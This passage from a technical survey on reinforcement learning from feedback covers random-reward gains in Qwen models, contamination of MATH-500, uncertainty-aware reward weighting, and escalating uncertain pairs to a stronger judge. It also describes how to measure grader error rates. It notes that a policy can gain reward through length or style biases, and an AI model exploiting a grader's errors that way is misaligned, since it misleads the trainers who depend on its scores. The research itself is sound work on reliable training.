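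The original explanation was clipping. GRPO stops reinforcing a token once its probability has grown by a set factor, usually about 1.2. A token at 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, and a token at 0.9 never reaches the limit. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes the resulting bias towards tokens that are already likely. Random advantages would average out in an unclipped update, but clipping cuts off more of the increases for rare tokens, so the policy does more of what it already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in the style of computer code, which may help it on these problems.

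Later work suggested instead that the model had seen the test problems during pretraining. Given 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark without such leaks, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Another study found the clipping bias too small to provide a useful signal. It also found gains in models outside the Qwen family and attributed them to the strength of the starting model. These studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, and the survey does not settle the question.

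There is good evidence of contamination for MATH-500, but contamination can't easily explain gains on other models. Trainers therefore have reason to include a control run with random marks and to test more than one model family. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

### Weighting uncertain scores

A reward model that knew when it was likely to be wrong could limit the damage. One approach trains several reward models and lowers a response's score when they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the size of the reduction for normally distributed scores with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$:

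$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{s^2}{2\beta}$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of the drift penalty. With $\beta = 0.5$, a response with a mean score of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1 drops to 1.0, while one with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 drops to 1.46, so the second now ranks higher. When $\beta$ is small, the formula can push a score below the lowest one any of the models gave. The formula also can't detect an error that all the models share, such as the same preference for length. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test the formula in training.

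Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, change GRPO's advantages instead. Their reward model learns from ratings and predicts a range for each score, which they calibrate on held-out data. A wider range implies a larger noise variance $\sigma_i^2$. After subtracting the group mean $\mu$, the method gives response $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_i^2}\cdot\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma_s}$$

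where $\sigma_s^2$ is the group's variance minus the average noise variance. A very uncertain score therefore has little effect on its own response.

In the paper's example, a concise, correct response scores 8.0 and a padded one scores 20.0 by mistake. The group of four has a mean of 9.0, so ordinary GRPO gives the two responses advantages of −0.15 and +1.66. The new weight shrinks the padded response's advantage to almost zero. But the weight is never negative, so the good response's advantage stays negative, and it may become more negative because $\sigma_s$ is smaller than the ordinary standard deviation. Leaving the uncertain score out of the baseline would fix this, because the other three responses average 5.33 and the good one would be 2.67 above that.

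The experiments measured how well the reward model predicted ratings on the half of the test responses it was most certain about. On HelpSteer it explained 54.3% of the variance, compared with 52.7% for the best alternatives and 35.7% for an ordinary model on a random half. The corresponding figures on UltraFeedback were 79.4%, 77.0% and 56.3%. These results show that the ranges identify unreliable scores, but Pan, Yang and colleagues did not train a policy with the new advantages. Their calibration also relies on data that resemble the training set, and RLHF steadily moves the policy away from that set.

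*CleanRM* (2026), from the same group, uses a small set of trusted labels to estimate the error rates $c_0$ and $c_1$ for each response, then corrects the reward model's training. On HelpSteer with simulated errors, the explained variance was 0.343 with individual rates, 0.100 with one rate for all responses, and −0.187 without correction, which is worse than always predicting the average. The simulated errors varied by response, which favours the method. After GRPO, Qwen3-8B's safety score on HarmBench was 0.794 with the corrected reward model and 0.665 with the uncorrected one.

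### Asking a stronger judge

Prompt offsets make the uncertainty of a Bradley-Terry score hard to measure, because two equally good reward models may give the same response very different scores. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by training a model on 6,766 human preferences to predict the score difference between two responses. The model also outputs an uncertainty estimate, which grows as a pair looks less like the training data. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, judges the pair instead. The method then computes an ordinary leave-one-out advantage from the differences.

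On RewardBench, the small model alone picked the better response 87.3% of the time. Sending the most uncertain 42.5% of pairs to the judge raised this to 91.6%, while sending the same number at random gave 89.1%. Using the judge for every pair gave 92.3%.

RM-Bench is harder, and in its most difficult part the worse response's style makes it look better. The small model got only 44.9% of these pairs right, which is below chance. Sending 44% of the whole benchmark's pairs to the judge raised accuracy on this part to 65.3% when the pairs were selected by uncertainty and 59.1% when they were selected at random. Using the judge for every pair gave 78.9%. Selecting by uncertainty therefore corrects some errors caused by style bias, but the small model often has low uncertainty on pairs it gets wrong.

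The gains in training were smaller. Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 20,000 prompts with groups of four. The model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, rose from 24.5% to 28.1% without the judge. It reached 29.8% when the judge decided 18% of pairs, compared with 28.5% when a similar number of pairs were sent to the judge at random.

### Telling the two problems apart

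A trainer can tell which problem dominates by relabelling a sample of responses. A reasonable start is 100 prompts with four responses each, graded by people or by a more reliable judge that doesn't see the original scores. For each prompt, the new labels show which responses are above and below average. The trainer then counts how many responses the original scores would push the wrong way, first with the raw scores and then after subtracting each prompt's mean score.

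If sign errors are common before centring and rare afterwards, the scores mainly lack a reference point, and a baseline is enough. Errors that remain after centring suggest a problem with the grader. In the example with the length bonus, both the raw and the centred scores push two of the four responses the wrong way. Without the bonus, the raw scores would still push two the wrong way, but centring would correct both.

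Some remaining errors may come from the test itself. Grading a few responses twice shows how often the new labels disagree. Responses very close to the average are best left out.

Verifier marks have no offset to remove, so the useful figures are $c_0$, the share of bad responses that pass, and $c_1$, the share of good responses that fail. Suppose a verifier passes 310 of 1,000 responses and fails 690. The trainer relabels 100 of each and finds 23 false passes and 9 false failures. Scaled up to all 1,000 responses, that is about 71 false passes and 62 false failures, so about 301 responses were good and 699 bad. This gives $c_0 = 71/699 = 0.10$ and $c_1 = 62/301 = 0.21$. The share of passes that were wrong, 23%, is more than twice $c_0$, so using it in place of $c_0$ would make the verifier look much worse than it is.

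The trainer should then compare error rates across lengths and formats among responses that deserve the same mark. If the rates clearly differ, the policy can gain reward by changing its style. The trainer should repeat this check during training, because a grader's errors change with the policy. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that caught 68% of wrong responses from weak models but only 17% from stronger ones.
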